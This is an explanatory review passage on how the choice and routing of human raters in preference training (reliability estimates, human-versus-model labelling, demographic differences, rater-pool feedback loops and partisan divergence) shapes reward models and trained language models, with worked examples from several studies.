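*Active teacher selection for reward learning* adds the decision of when to ask for feedback. In its main test, a program recommends AI conferences to a student. Each conference publishes a different mix of papers on applications, benchmarks and theory, and the program isn't told how much the student values each type. Each day it either recommends a conference or asks one of three professors to compare two types of paper. One professor answers at random (β = 0), one almost at random (β = 0.01) and one almost perfectly (β = 50).

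The researchers ran 20 versions of this task 25 times each. A program that could choose its professor learned the values more accurately and earned more than a program that was assigned one at random. The program with the random professor typically failed to find the best conference.

The result is unsurprising with these three professors. In the paper's example, an application paper is worth 8 and a theory paper 1, yet the second professor would prefer the application paper only 52% of the time. Asking a professor at random therefore wastes about two questions in three. Real raters who have passed a screening test probably differ much less than these professors do, so there would be less to gain from choosing among them.

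All three papers assume that teachers share the same underlying scores and differ only in reliability. The assumption fits another experiment in *Active teacher selection for reward learning*, where the "teachers" are COVID-19 symptom surveys, antigen tests and PCR tests, because a patient either has the virus or doesn't, and some tests detect it better than others. The assumption fits people less well. Barnett and colleagues mention that diners may disagree about which restaurant is best, but leave that problem to future work.

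### When a dissenter looks careless

To choose raters this way, a program needs an estimate of each rater's β. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* supplies a formula for it. Take a pair in which one response is better, and let P be the chance that the rater picks the worse one. Then

estimated β = ln(1/P − 1)

up to a scaling factor that is the same for everyone who judges that pair. A rater who picks the worse response 20% of the time gets 1.39, and one who tosses a coin gets 0.

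On a contested pair, somebody has to decide which response counts as worse. Suppose the developer follows the majority, which prefers the cautious response. The estimates are then:

| Rater | Picks the cautious response | Estimated β |
|---|---|---|
| Typical member of A | 80% | 1.39 |
| Coin-tosser | 50% | 0 |
| Typical member of B | 30% | −0.85 |
| Committed dissenter | 5% | −2.94 |

Like Cai and Li's attentiveness score, β can't be negative, so the last three raters all get zero, and the committed dissenter gets the same score as the coin-tosser. An answer from a rater with β = 0 carries no information, so a program that routes tasks to get informative answers would send the contested comparisons to members of A. Of the pooled answers, 80% would favor caution, in a population where 55% prefer it.

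A program that kept negative values of β would count the committed dissenter as a very informative rater, because Fisher information depends on the square of β. The program might ask this person often and take each vote for the bolder response as evidence for the cautious one.

This matters even when raters agree on most comparisons. Suppose four in five comparisons have a clear answer, which everyone gets right 95% of the time, and the rest are contested. Members of A will agree with the majority on 92% of all comparisons and members of B on 82%. Both groups are equally competent, but a single β fitted to each person's whole record will be higher for A. A rule that always picks the rater with the highest β would then assign every contested comparison to A.

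The estimation formula uses only how often a rater picks the supposedly better response, so it can't distinguish a rater who answers at random from one with firm but different preferences. Repeating some questions, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend, would separate the two.

*Active teacher selection for reward learning* warns that β could correlate with seniority, education or cultural background, and that a program with biased estimates of β might ask some groups too rarely. It recommends fairness limits on who gets asked, and audits of the estimates. But the paper tested its formula on two simulated teachers with the same values and different reliability (β of 0.01 and 1). The formula estimated their reliability fairly accurately, but the test couldn't show how it would affect a teacher whose values differed from the others'.

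Algorithms can also choose raters so that the answers better reflect the range of views in the population. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) describes a 2024 method by van der Meer and colleagues that does this by selecting people for representativeness and diversity. Under that goal, a group's frequent disagreement with the majority is a reason to select more of its members.

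Coyne writes that developers choosing raters must decide, among other things, how representative the raters should be, whether to draw them at random, and whether to dismiss raters who give too many unexpected answers. Developers' technical reports often justify these decisions only in part or not at all.

### A separate β for every topic

*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives each rater a separate β for each topic, so the same person can be reliable on music and unreliable on economics. According to Liu and colleagues, many methods for choosing raters still assume that a person is equally reliable on every subject. Their method chooses the pair of comparison and rater that most reduces the overall uncertainty in the reward model's parameters. After each answer or batch of answers, it refits the reward model and chooses again.

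In a simulation with 20 raters and five kinds of question, the researchers compared this with choosing only the rater, only the comparison, or neither:

| What the program chose | Error in the reward parameters |
|---|---|
| Neither (both random) | 3.30 |
| The rater | 2.16 |
| The comparison | 1.48 |
| Both | 1.25 |

Choosing the comparison helped more than choosing the rater. Once the program was choosing good comparisons, also choosing the rater reduced the error by only another 16%.

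The researchers also tested the method on real answers from the PRISM dataset. They sorted the participants into 14 groups and the prompts into 22 topics, estimated a β for each combination, and trained reward models on up to 5,000 comparisons selected from the existing data. They then used each reward model to pick the best of two to four responses to a prompt, and looked up the score the participant had given that response.

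On PRISM's 100-point scale, the picks averaged 69.7 when the program chose both the comparison and the rater, 69.3 when it chose only the rater, and 68.7 when it chose neither. When the program selected comparisons in larger batches, its lead over random selection fell from 1.0 point to 0.5. The gains were statistically significant but small, well below what the early simulations with hand-picked teachers might suggest.

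All 14 groups share one reward model in this experiment. If one group wants a different kind of answer to questions about religion, the fit can't represent that as a different preference and can only treat the group as less rational about religion. This may be a serious mistake in a dataset collected by deliberately asking people about their values and about controversial subjects. The fit also sets every group's β to 1 on one reference topic to fix the scale, which assumes that all the groups are equally reliable on that topic.

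The paper tests the method with wrong estimates of β and finds that it still works well. In that simulation, though, the researchers only overestimated β, which made careless raters look reliable. They didn't test the opposite error, where a reliable rater looks careless, and that is the error that would exclude a dissenter. The main results are also averages over all participants, so they could hide a loss for a small group whose answers the program rarely used.

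### A person or a language model

Developers can also send a comparison to a language model instead of a person. Language models now supply many preference labels because they are cheaper and faster than people. *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes a method from the research institute Ai2 for deciding which comparisons should go to people and which to a language model.

The researchers first built MultiPref, a dataset of more than 10,000 comparisons judged both by people recruited through Prolific and by GPT-4. They trained reward models on different mixtures of the human and GPT-4 judgments and tested each model on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. They then fit a simple regression to predict the benchmark score from how many comparisons of each kind went to people, such as those with long prompts or very similar responses. Finally, the program simulated new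 mixtures, predicted a score for each without training more reward models, and selected the mixture with the highest predicted score.

On MultiPref, a mixture with about 37% human answers scored higher than the fully human dataset. Miranda reports similar patterns for three other preference datasets.

Human answers helped most on prompts that raised a moderate safety concern and on prompts that were moderately complex, as measured by factors such as the number of requirements the user set. Miranda suggests that simple prompts may not need a person, while very complex ones may be at least as hard for people as for the model. This explanation is plausible, but Miranda doesn't test it in the post.

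"Better" here means a higher score on RewardBench, which labels one response in each pair as the right choice. If people disagree with the benchmark because they want something different, their answers lower the score and the program learns to send such comparisons to GPT-4. This resembles matching raters to a requester's taste, with the benchmark's labels in place of the requester's preferences. It works well where the labels rest on facts, such as whether a piece of code runs, but is harder to justify where they rest on taste.

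A language model isn't a member of the target population, so its entire routing share is excess. It may also give the same verdict nearly every time on a question that divides people. Suppose 55% of the population prefers cautious responses, people answer 37% of such comparisons, and the language model answers the rest and always prefers caution. Then 83% of the pooled verdicts favor caution (0.37 × 55% + 63%). If the model always prefers the bolder response, only 20% do. The actual effect depends on which comparisons people answer. If the prompts of moderate safety concern are also the ones that divide people most, sending them to people would reduce the skew where it is likely to be largest.

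*Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* argues that a selection rule should decide whether to ask a person or a model, and also which person or model to ask, for example someone from a minority group. The method Miranda describes makes only the first decision.

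## What changes in a model when the raters change

Choosing raters by skill, taste or background affects users only if it changes the trained model. Looking at finished models can't settle whether it does. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) found that reward models poorly match the opinions of several demographic groups on controversial topics, but the cause could be the raters, the pretraining text or the training method.

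A better test is to train copies of one model on different people's answers. In a few experiments, researchers have done this or come close by swapping one set of raters for another, which shows how much the choice of raters affects the model. None of these experiments varies routing in a working system, where people pick tasks, skip them or fail to qualify, so they don't show how often real routing produces such a swap.

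### The same items, rated by different groups

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the fullest experiment, reported in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany through Prolific and showed each person five responses picked at random from a pool of 1,761. Participants rated every response from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree" on five qualities: toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings. Every group rated random draws from the same pool, whereas PRISM's participants judged answers to their own questions.

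The prompts were all about gender, and many were hostile. An uncensored model wrote the responses, sometimes instructed to answer as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy, so some of the answers were very different from each other.

Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. If half of women rated a response at or above a given toxicity level, about 45% of men would. The odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 27% higher for conservatives than for liberals, and 44% higher for Black participants than for white participants. Neither politics nor ethnicity had a clear effect on toxicity ratings.

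Ali and colleagues then paired higher-rated responses with lower-rated ones and used direct preference optimization to train a separate model on each group's pairs. They did this with seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, using equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' output for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, and for emotional awareness, as either 0 or 1.

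| Raters compared | Quality scored | Difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 |

A difference of 0.049 means that GPT-4o-mini labeled about five more responses per hundred as emotionally aware. The effects were consistent across the seven models and limited to the quality that people had rated. For instance, a model trained on women's toxicity ratings scored no differently on emotional awareness.

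In all three contrasts, the models trained on the harsher raters' feedback scored better. Women saw more toxicity, and the models trained on their ratings were less toxic. Liberals and white participants gave lower marks for emotional awareness, and the models trained on their ratings scored higher on it. Perhaps harsher raters distinguish more sharply between good and bad responses, which gives training a clearer signal.

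But the result also depends on the judge. Black participants may have a different standard for emotional awareness than the one GPT-4o-mini applies, so a model could improve by their standard while scoring lower by the judge's. Two human experts agreed with the automatic scores 85% of the time on 50 responses, which supports the scores in general but is little evidence of whose standard they follow. Ali and colleagues didn't ask the original groups to rate the trained models, so the experiment shows that the models differ, but not that either group got a model it would like better.

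The three differences in the table probably aren't typical of all groups and qualities, because the researchers chose contrasts in which the ratings had already differed. Each one also compares a model trained only on one group's ratings with a model trained only on another's, and routing will rarely shift the mix of raters that far. If the effect grows in proportion to a group's share of the ratings, which nobody has tested, raising women's share from 50% to 80% would lower toxicity by only about 0.01.

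There are reasons to expect larger effects elsewhere. The study had 138 Black participants, so the models in that comparison learned from at most 690 ratings per group, and the researchers adjusted only a small set of added weights. The earlier calculation, in which a 15-point skew almost eliminated the cautious response, assumed a model trained to its optimum. Commercial training lies somewhere between the study and that calculation. An average over many prompts can also hide a large change on a few of them.

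### Disagreement inside each group

Ali and colleagues also measured how far members of each group agreed about toxicity, using Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 if people who rate the same response always agree, and 0 if their ratings differ as much as ratings picked at random. It was 0.33 among conservatives, 0.35 among white participants, 0.39 among liberals and 0.44 among Black participants. It was 0.38 for both women and men. Two women rating the same response therefore disagreed 62% as much as chance would predict, so a developer who assumes women share a single opinion will be wrong about many of them.

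How the researchers handled these disagreements affected the trained model more than the raters' gender did. They trained models on everyone's toxicity ratings, processed in five ways:

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity from the untrained model |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each response | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| One randomly chosen rating | −0.146 |
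| Only responses with full agreement | −0.039 |

Replacing every rating with the majority's costs 0.084, more than twice the difference between female and male raters.

Part of this may reflect how much data each method keeps. Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the responses, so insisting on full agreement leaves only about 260 of them, and a model that has seen so few examples will change less. But the amount of data can't easily explain the poor result for majority voting, because averaging also leaves one label per response and did almost as well as keeping everything. Unlike a majority vote, an average can partly reflect a dissenting rating. If two people strongly disagree that a response is toxic and a third strongly agrees, the majority's rating is 1 and the rounded average is 2.

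How much toxicity fell also depended on the training algorithm. When Ali and colleagues trained for both qualities at once, direct preference optimization cut toxicity by 0.159, while group relative policy optimization cut it by 0.020. The second method generates several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

Even with these numbers, developers should consider both the algorithm and the raters. The raters determine the direction in which training moves the model, and a more effective algorithm moves it further in that direction. Stronger training might therefore widen the gap between models trained on ratings from different groups.

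### An older experiment on fairness

*Whose Preferences?* (Agis Lerner, Ash and colleagues, 2024) studied content moderation with models that are now very old. The researchers showed 1,000 people from Mechanical Turk and Prolific 20 pairs each of often toxic comments. The comments in a pair differed only in the group they mentioned, such as Catholics in one and women in the other. Participants said whether it would be unfair to delete one comment but not the other, then guessed how the average American would answer. The researchers had picked the 1,500 pairs on which earlier raters disagreed most.

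Age, politics and education predicted people's own answers. People aged 38 or over had 15% lower odds than younger people of accepting unequal treatment. (The paper's discussion says the opposite, but its table and label definitions imply this direction.) Political independents had 19% lower odds than Democrats, and people who stopped at high school had 21% lower odds than those with a bachelor's degree. Gender, race and LGBTQ+ identity didn't clearly predict people's own answers, though race and LGBTQ+ identity did predict their guesses about the average American.

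Agis Lerner and colleagues then trained classifiers on different groups' answers, using BERT, a small language model from 2018. They had too few personal opinions for this, so the classifiers learned the guesses about the average American. The results for race, in balanced accuracy (a measure on which guessing scores 50%), were:

| Trained on answers from | Tested on non-white participants | Tested on white participants |
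|---|---|---|
| Non-white participants | 55.6% | 58.1% |
| White participants | 58.4% | 66.5% |

Training a classifier on a group's own answers did not always make it better at predicting that group. The classifier trained on white participants' answers predicted both groups' answers better than the classifier trained on the other group's. A classifier trained on men's answers predicted women's answers about as well as one trained on women's own (62.7% and 62.0%).

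Statistical tests on a mixed set of answers found that the classifiers' accuracy varied with the gender, race and age of the people who supplied the training data. But the groups supplied different amounts of data and may have differed in consistency, so a gap in accuracy needn't mean that the classifiers had learned different values. Ali and colleagues avoided the first problem by giving both groups the same number of ratings.

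An equal vote among nine classifiers, one for each group, gave better predictions for eight of the groups than a single classifier trained on everyone's data. The improvement may not come from giving groups equal weight, because combining several classifiers often improves accuracy regardless of their training data.

### Why a weak predictor can still shift the average

Demographic traits generally predict a particular person's answers poorly. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which traits such as age, gender, income, politics and education explained only a limited part of the variation between raters. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Orlikowski and colleagues that grouped raters by one trait at a time. Their model did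 no better with the real groups than with randomly shuffled ones.

It is tempting to infer that the demographic mix of a rater pool hardly matters. That doesn't follow, because predicting a person and shifting an average depend on the gap between groups in different ways. Take two equally large groups, and a pair of responses that splits the whole population evenly. If the groups' preference rates differ by some gap, then

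share of individual variation explained = gap²

The skew, as before, is the excess routing share times the gap itself. Squaring a small number makes it much smaller. A gap of 10 percentage points (55% against 45%) explains just 1% of the variation between people:

| Preference rates in the two groups | Variation explained | Correct guesses from group alone | Skew if one group supplies 80% of answers |
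|---|---|---|---|
| 51% and 49% | 0.04% | 51% | 0.6 points |
| 55% and 45% | 1% | 55% | 3 points |
| 60% and 40% | 4% | 60% | 6 points |
| 75% and 25% | 25% | 75% | 15 points |

In the second row, knowing someone's group barely helps predict their answer. Yet routing 80% of the work to one group moves the pooled signal by 3 points, while chance typically moves it by only about half a point with 10,000 independent answers. A large sample largely averages out individual differences but not the difference between the groups.

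Raters' traits explained only 2% of the variation in Li and colleagues' ratings of harmful prompts, but when two equal-sized groups choose between two options, that corresponds to a gap of 14 percentage points between the groups. A gap that size is enough to decide many close comparisons if the routing sends them mostly to one group.

By the same arithmetic, a profile is a poor basis for choosing one person to represent a group. A developer who asks one conservative what conservatives think will learn mostly about that person. Measuring a modest group difference reliably takes many conservatives.

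The effects of raters' traits also seem strongest when the content concerns the rater's own group, as when LGBTQ people judge homophobic comments, according to *Beyond Demographics* (2025). *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* reports that combinations of traits explain substantially more than single traits do. A system that matches raters on several traits and sends them questions about their own communities could therefore produce more skew than studies of one trait across all topics suggest.

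### When the overall ranking hides the change

Averages can also hide disagreement on individual comparisons. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used MultiPref, the dataset behind the experiment on dividing work between people and GPT-4. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts had judged each of its 10,461 comparisons. The paper examined the 2,885 comparisons on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. Crowdworkers and experts gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these, counting ties, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. Yet both groups ranked the dataset's six models in the same order.

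The identical rankings are weak evidence that the choice of pool doesn't matter. Switching pools typically moved a model's win rate by about two percentage points, and most of the six models were further apart than that. Jha estimates that the same shifts would change at least one position in a ranking of ten evenly spaced models 86% of the time.

The 9.2% could also mislead, but in the other direction. Suppose both pools have identical opinions, with 82% of each preferring the same response on every comparison. When two crowdworkers agree with each other and two experts agree with each other, the two pairs would still pick opposite winners about 9% of the time by chance. With only two people per pool, reversals on individual comparisons can't show that experts and crowdworkers want different things.

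Jha did find one sign of a systematic difference. Three language models that judged the same comparisons all agreed more with the crowd than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. A developer who replaces expert raters with a language model to save money may therefore also shift the feedback towards the crowd's answers. Jha suggests that reward models would inherit differences on individual comparisons too, since they learn from each one, but didn't train any to test this.

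### One person's effect on everyone else

Ali and colleagues exchanged whole groups. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, ask how a single rater's participation affects other people. They start with the benefit that person m gets from a model:

benefit to m = average over pairs of gap(m) × (q − 1/2)

Here q is the chance that the model gives the first response in a pair, and gap(m) is how much more person m values that response than the second. A model that gives either response with equal chance has a benefit of zero for everyone, so someone with a negative benefit would prefer that model.

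The participation externality of person n on person m is then

benefit to m from a model trained with n's answers − benefit to m from a model trained without them

Suppose five people judge one pair of responses. Three prefer the cautious response and two the bolder one, and everyone values their preferred response 1 unit more than the other. The model gives each response as often as people choose it, so the cautious response appears 60% of the time and its supporters each get a benefit of 0.10 over an even split. Without one of the two dissenters, it would appear 75% of the time and they would each get 0.25. That dissenter's externality is therefore −0.15 on each of the three and +0.15 on the other dissenter. The negative externality here is just the effect of a vote on people who disagree with it, and doesn't mean that anyone has done something wrong.

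The assumption that the model copies people's choices in proportion has some theoretical support. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that ordinary RLHF gives each person the same average benefit as a lottery that picks one rater at random for each pair and follows that rater's choice. A rater's chance of being picked is their routing share on that pair, which may differ from pair to pair. The proof assumes that everyone's preferences are weighted sums of the same features of a response, and that users' questions come in the same proportions as the training comparisons.

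Another of their results shows how much power developers gain by controlling who answers each pair. Without changing anyone's answers, they can train a model to produce any set of scores whose gap on every pair lies between the raters' smallest and largest gaps for that pair.

In the earlier example of X, Y and Z, group A ranks X first and Z last, and group B has the reverse order. If A supplies 11% of the answers on X–Y, 89% on Y–Z and half on X–Z, Y beats both X and Z with 73% of the answers, while X and Z tie. Bradley–Terry scores fit these figures exactly and put Y first, although neither group does. Y might be a decent compromise, but it wins only because of how the comparisons were assigned. If each group supplied half the answers on every pair, all three responses would tie. The developer would see no cycle or misfit in this version that could reveal the problem.

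Wojtowicz and colleagues studied these effects with real people's preferences, using Community Alignment, a public dataset of over 200,000 comparisons from more than 3,000 people in five countries. They kept the 2,387 people with at least 20 answers, described each response by 15 features, and estimated how much each person valued each feature. These estimates correctly predicted 74.5% of the choices not used to fit them. They then calculated how much everyone would benefit under several ways of combining the preferences.

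Benefits varied widely. Some people did worse than they would have with a coin toss, both under ordinary RLHF and when the model maximised the average benefit. The researchers also tried a rule that maximises the average while keeping everybody above a floor. It protected the people at the bottom but lowered the average, and a small number of people accounted for the drop. Leaving one of these people out of the calculation made everyone else much better off, because the rule no longer had to keep that person above the floor.

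Whether that is a fault in the rule or an acceptable consequence of protecting somebody is a moral question. Including someone whom the model would otherwise harm appears to burden others because the rule takes that person's interests into account. A developer who used externalities to decide which raters to drop would remove the people the floor was meant to protect.

The individual figures are also imprecise. When Wojtowicz and colleagues split each person's comparisons into two random halves and calculated the externalities from each, the two sets of results correlated at only 0.39, so the calculation can't reliably identify who helps or harms whom. It also rests entirely on the fitted preferences, since they didn't retrain a language model with and without any person's answers.

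In ordinary RLHF, one person normally has little influence. If 2,387 people supply equal shares of the answers on a pair, removing one person changes the pooled signal by at most 0.04 percentage points. But routing can concentrate that influence. If the same ten people answer every comparison about a rare disease, removing one person can move the signal on those comparisons by as much as ten percentage points.

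## Feedback loops between model behaviour and the rater pool

A released model can change who rates it, because people who dislike it can stop using it and therefore stop rating it. Those who like it stay and supply more of the next round's answers, so the next model suits them even better. Unlike a one-time swap of raters, this effect can repeat each round. A developer could unintentionally end up with a model for a shrinking part of the original public, even while following the collected answers faithfully in every round.

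### A majority that grows without persuading anyone

Suppose 1,000 people rate a model on some scale of taste, such as how blunt its answers should be. A majority of 600 want it at +1 and a minority of 400 want it at −1. After each round of feedback, the developer sets the model at the average position of the current raters, and then some of them leave:

fraction retained = 1 − (distance to the model) / 4

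The model starts at 0.2, which is 0.8 away from the majority, who keep 80% of their members, and 1.2 away from the minority, who keep 70%.

| Round | Majority | Minority | Majority's share | Model's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 600 | 400 | 60.0% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 480 | 280 | 63.2% | 0.26 |
| 2 | 392 | 192 | 67.1% | 0.34 |
| 3 | 327 | 127 | 72.0% | 0.44 |
| 8 | 209 | 9 | 96.0% | 0.92 |

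Both groups lose the same number of people each round (120, then 88, then 64), which is a larger share of the minority. An exact 50–50 split would last forever under these rules, but a 51% majority would reach about 60% after eight rounds.

Newcomers can stop the majority's share from growing, depending on how many join each group. If 120 people join each group every round, they exactly replace the first round's losses and the majority stays at 60%. If the 240 newcomers instead match the original public's split, with 144 joining the majority and 96 the minority, the majority's share still grows, but more slowly, reaching 66.9% after three rounds instead of 72.0%.

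If the developer instead uses a fixed quota, always taking 60% of the answers from the majority and 40% from the minority, the model stays at 0.2. Minority raters still leave faster. After three rounds, 307 majority raters and 137 minority raters remain, so each minority rater has to answer about one and a half times as many comparisons as a majority rater. In practice, the minority raters who remain may also be the ones who minded the model least, and a quota can't correct for that.

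### When an equal split is unstable

The example is a special case of a model by Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. They had speech recognisers and text prediction in mind, not preference training. For each group,

users next round = users this round × fraction retained + newcomers

When a group's loss is higher, meaning the model serves it worse, a smaller fraction of its members stay. Each round, the developer retrains the model to minimise the average loss over everyone present in that round.

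Hashimoto and colleagues asked when two equally large, equally well-served groups would stay that way. Their condition is a statement about matrices, but it becomes simple for groups at +1 and −1 with equal numbers of newcomers. A small lead grows if

gain in retention when the model moves one unit towards a group > fraction of that group leaving each round

Turnover shrinks a group's lead in head count, because the newcomers who replace departing raters come equally from each group. The gain in retention increases the lead. In the worked example, the fraction leaving and the gain in retention are both 0.25 at an even split, so a lead neither grows nor shrinks. If another 10% of all raters left each round for unrelated reasons, such as a new job, the fraction leaving would be 0.35 and the groups would drift back to equal size.

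Hashimoto and colleagues give an example with the opposite result. A group's loss is its squared distance from the model, and the fraction of the group retained is exp(−loss). At an even split, 63% of each group leaves every round, but retention rises at a rate of 0.74 per unit of distance as the model moves towards a group, so a small lead grows by about 10% a round.

They also considered a model that takes the median position instead of the average. It jumps to the larger group's position as soon as there is a larger group, and no retention function can then keep the split stable. This matters for language models, because training with a weak penalty can turn a narrow majority among raters into a nearly certain response. The harder the training pushes towards the winning side, the closer it comes to the median case. (That is an inference from the mathematics; the paper doesn't discuss preference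 training.)

Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, used the same equation and proved that a shift, once it starts, continues in the same direction. Their main assumption is that whenever a group's share rises, the model gets better for that group and worse for the other. They also worked out where the shares settle:

size of A / size of B = (newcomers to A / newcomers to B) × (fraction of B leaving / fraction of A leaving)

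A steady supply of newcomers keeps the minority from vanishing, as long as the better-served group also keeps losing some members. In the worked example, with 10% unrelated departures and newcomers who split 60–40, the majority loses 21% of its members each round and the minority loses 49%, so the majority settles at 77% of the pool.

Zhang and colleagues recommend equalising whatever drives people away across groups. In the example, this means putting the model at 0, where both groups lose the same fraction and the original 60–40 split survives. But the average of that population is 0.2, so a developer who sets the model at the average of a representative pool drives the minority out. Keeping the pool representative requires giving the minority more than its proportional weight. It is not obvious which to prefer, and a developer can't compare the two without first naming a target population.

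Zhang and colleagues simulated all the departures in their study, so it doesn't show how well real people fit the retention curve. Hashimoto and colleagues came closer to testing this with an experiment on Mechanical Turk. Workers typed tweets in either African-American English or Standard American English, helped by autocomplete systems trained on different mixtures of the two. They then rated their satisfaction and said whether they would keep using such a system. The researchers collected 1,000 responses, fitted a retention curve to them and simulated the rest of the feedback loop.

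In that simulation, the standard method kept about 70% of the minority-dialect users. A method that gives extra weight to the worst-served examples, without needing to know anyone's group, kept about 85%. But nobody in the test abandoned a product, and workers typed in assigned dialects that may not have been their own.

### When users can switch to a rival

People who dislike one chatbot can usually try another. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022) analyses markets in which users move towards the service that suits them and each service retrains on its current users. Under its assumptions, each sub-population uses only one service in every stable outcome. The paper presents this as better than a market with one service for everyone, since people who would have been stuck with a bad model find a good one.

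*Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) gives a less optimistic result for a similar market. Users sometimes pick the most accurate service and sometimes stick with a favourite for other reasons, such as habit or brand loyalty. If those other reasons decide at least half the time, the paper shows that there can be a market in which some service becomes arbitrarily bad for the population as a whole, even though one model could serve everyone well. The service gets no data from the people it would serve badly, so it can't learn to serve them.

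The two results are compatible because *Emergent specialization* measures how well people do with the service they end up using, while Narang and colleagues measure how well each model would serve everybody. The second measure matters to a company whose target population includes more than its own customers.

### Partisan audiences and diverging models

In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to language models. They describe a "centrifugal alignment spiral", in which Democrats and Republicans choose different models, each model learns from its own users, and the growing differences between the models make users more likely to choose along party lines.

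The evidence for the initial sorting comes from a companion experiment with 1,884 Americans, who judged the output of four AI systems and later chose one to use in a task that paid for accurate answers. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The partisan gap in choices was 10.3 percentage points in an initial task and 19.9 points in the later paid one. Participants returned to a model they had previously preferred 71% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random choice.

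Törnberg and colleagues showed some participants the models' brand names and others neutral labels. Their loyalty estimates imply repeat rates of about 77% with names and 65% without. Brands therefore seem to add to loyalty, but people also returned to models they couldn't name.

People can sort themselves by a chatbot's reputation even when the underlying model is the same. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent...*, let 293 Americans choose between two fact-checking chatbots. Both ran on GPT-5.1 but had different instructions and news sources, and the researchers introduced each with a list of example outlets, such as The Guardian for one and Fox News for the other. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning bot, and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. These gaps are large, but a list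 of partisan news outlets is a much clearer political signal than most chatbots give.

Törnberg and colleagues trained pairs of identical models on feedback from simulated raters. In each pair, one model's raters were 90% Democratic and 10% Republican, and the other's were the reverse. For each of 500 survey questions, the base model wrote eight candidate answers, and 50 raters each supplied one comparison. Each rater preferred the available answer most popular among real members of their party in Pew surveys to the least popular one. The researchers then applied direct preference optimization and tested the models on 160 new questions that divide the parties.

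The two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, chose different answers on 40.9% of the new questions, averaged over five runs. The figure was 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1% for Mistral-7B. In all 15 runs, the copy with the mostly Democratic audience gave answers that leaned more Democratic on average.

The political shift was smaller than these percentages suggest. Törnberg and colleagues also measured each answer's support among Democrats minus its support among Republicans. The update rates they report imply that the paired models differed by only about 2 to 4 percentage points on this measure. Many of the changed answers must therefore have been politically neutral or have cancelled each other out. Some of the changes may be training noise, which the experiment could not measure because it had no pairs of models that received the same audience's feedback.

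The set-up also made the feedback unusually partisan. The researchers picked the most divisive questions, and their simulated Democrats all followed the party's most popular view, even where many real Democrats disagree with it. This repeats the majority-vote effect within each party. Törnberg and colleagues call the 90–10 contrast a stress test, not an estimate of how divided real audiences are. The results also depended heavily on the strength of training. Under a gentler setting, the Qwen models differed on just 3.1% of questions and the Mistral models on 3.8%.

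To test whether feedback about one subject, such as taxes, changes what a model says about another, such as immigration, the researchers removed one of four broad subjects from training and tested the models only on that subject. The Qwen copies still disagreed on 39.8% of questions on average, or 33.7% with a different prompt format, and the difference was in the expected direction in every run. Mistral showed a stable political shift mainly on economic policy and welfare. GPT-OSS models also disagreed with each other, but the direction varied with the subject and the prompt. One of the subjects, foreign policy, had only eight test questions. Feedback can therefore affect answers on subjects left out of training, and the effect was strong for one small model, but it doesn't seem to hold generally.

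### Pooling the feedback

A company with several models, or several companies willing to cooperate, could train them all on feedback from the combined public. Törnberg and colleagues tested this on an even smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, by replacing part of each partisan audience with simulated raters drawn from the whole survey population:

| Feedback from the whole population | Questions answered differently |
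|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

Each row comes from one training run, and results vary between runs. In a separate test with the same model, 90–10 audiences and number of raters, but a different random seed, the models disagreed on 26.9% of questions instead of 31.9%. That difference is far too small to explain a drop from 31.9% to 3.8%. But random variation could explain the steps in the separate test, where disagreement rose from 20.6% to 26.9% to 32.9% as the number of raters per question went from 10 to 20 to 50, because each step is about as large as the difference between seeds.

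Pooling makes the models agree with each other, but whether they also agree with the target population depends on who is in the pool. Törnberg and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to decide whose preferences define the shared target.

They also explored letting a single model adapt to each user. After training on examples that stated the user's party, Mistral gave Democrats and Republicans different answers on 19% to 24% of questions, while Qwen did so on only 3% to 4%. These results come from one run per model. Such a model might keep users from both groups and so weaken the sorting, but it would tell the two groups different things.

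### Simulating the whole loop

To join the two halves, Törnberg and colleagues built an agent-based model, a simulation in which many individuals follow simple rules. It has 5,000 users with fixed political positions between −1 and 1, half of them clustered around −0.4 and half around +0.4. Four AI models start close to 0. At each step every user picks a model, with closer ones more likely, and a number α sets how strongly closeness matters. Each AI model then moves:

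new position = old position + η × (average feedback from its users − old position) − λ × old position

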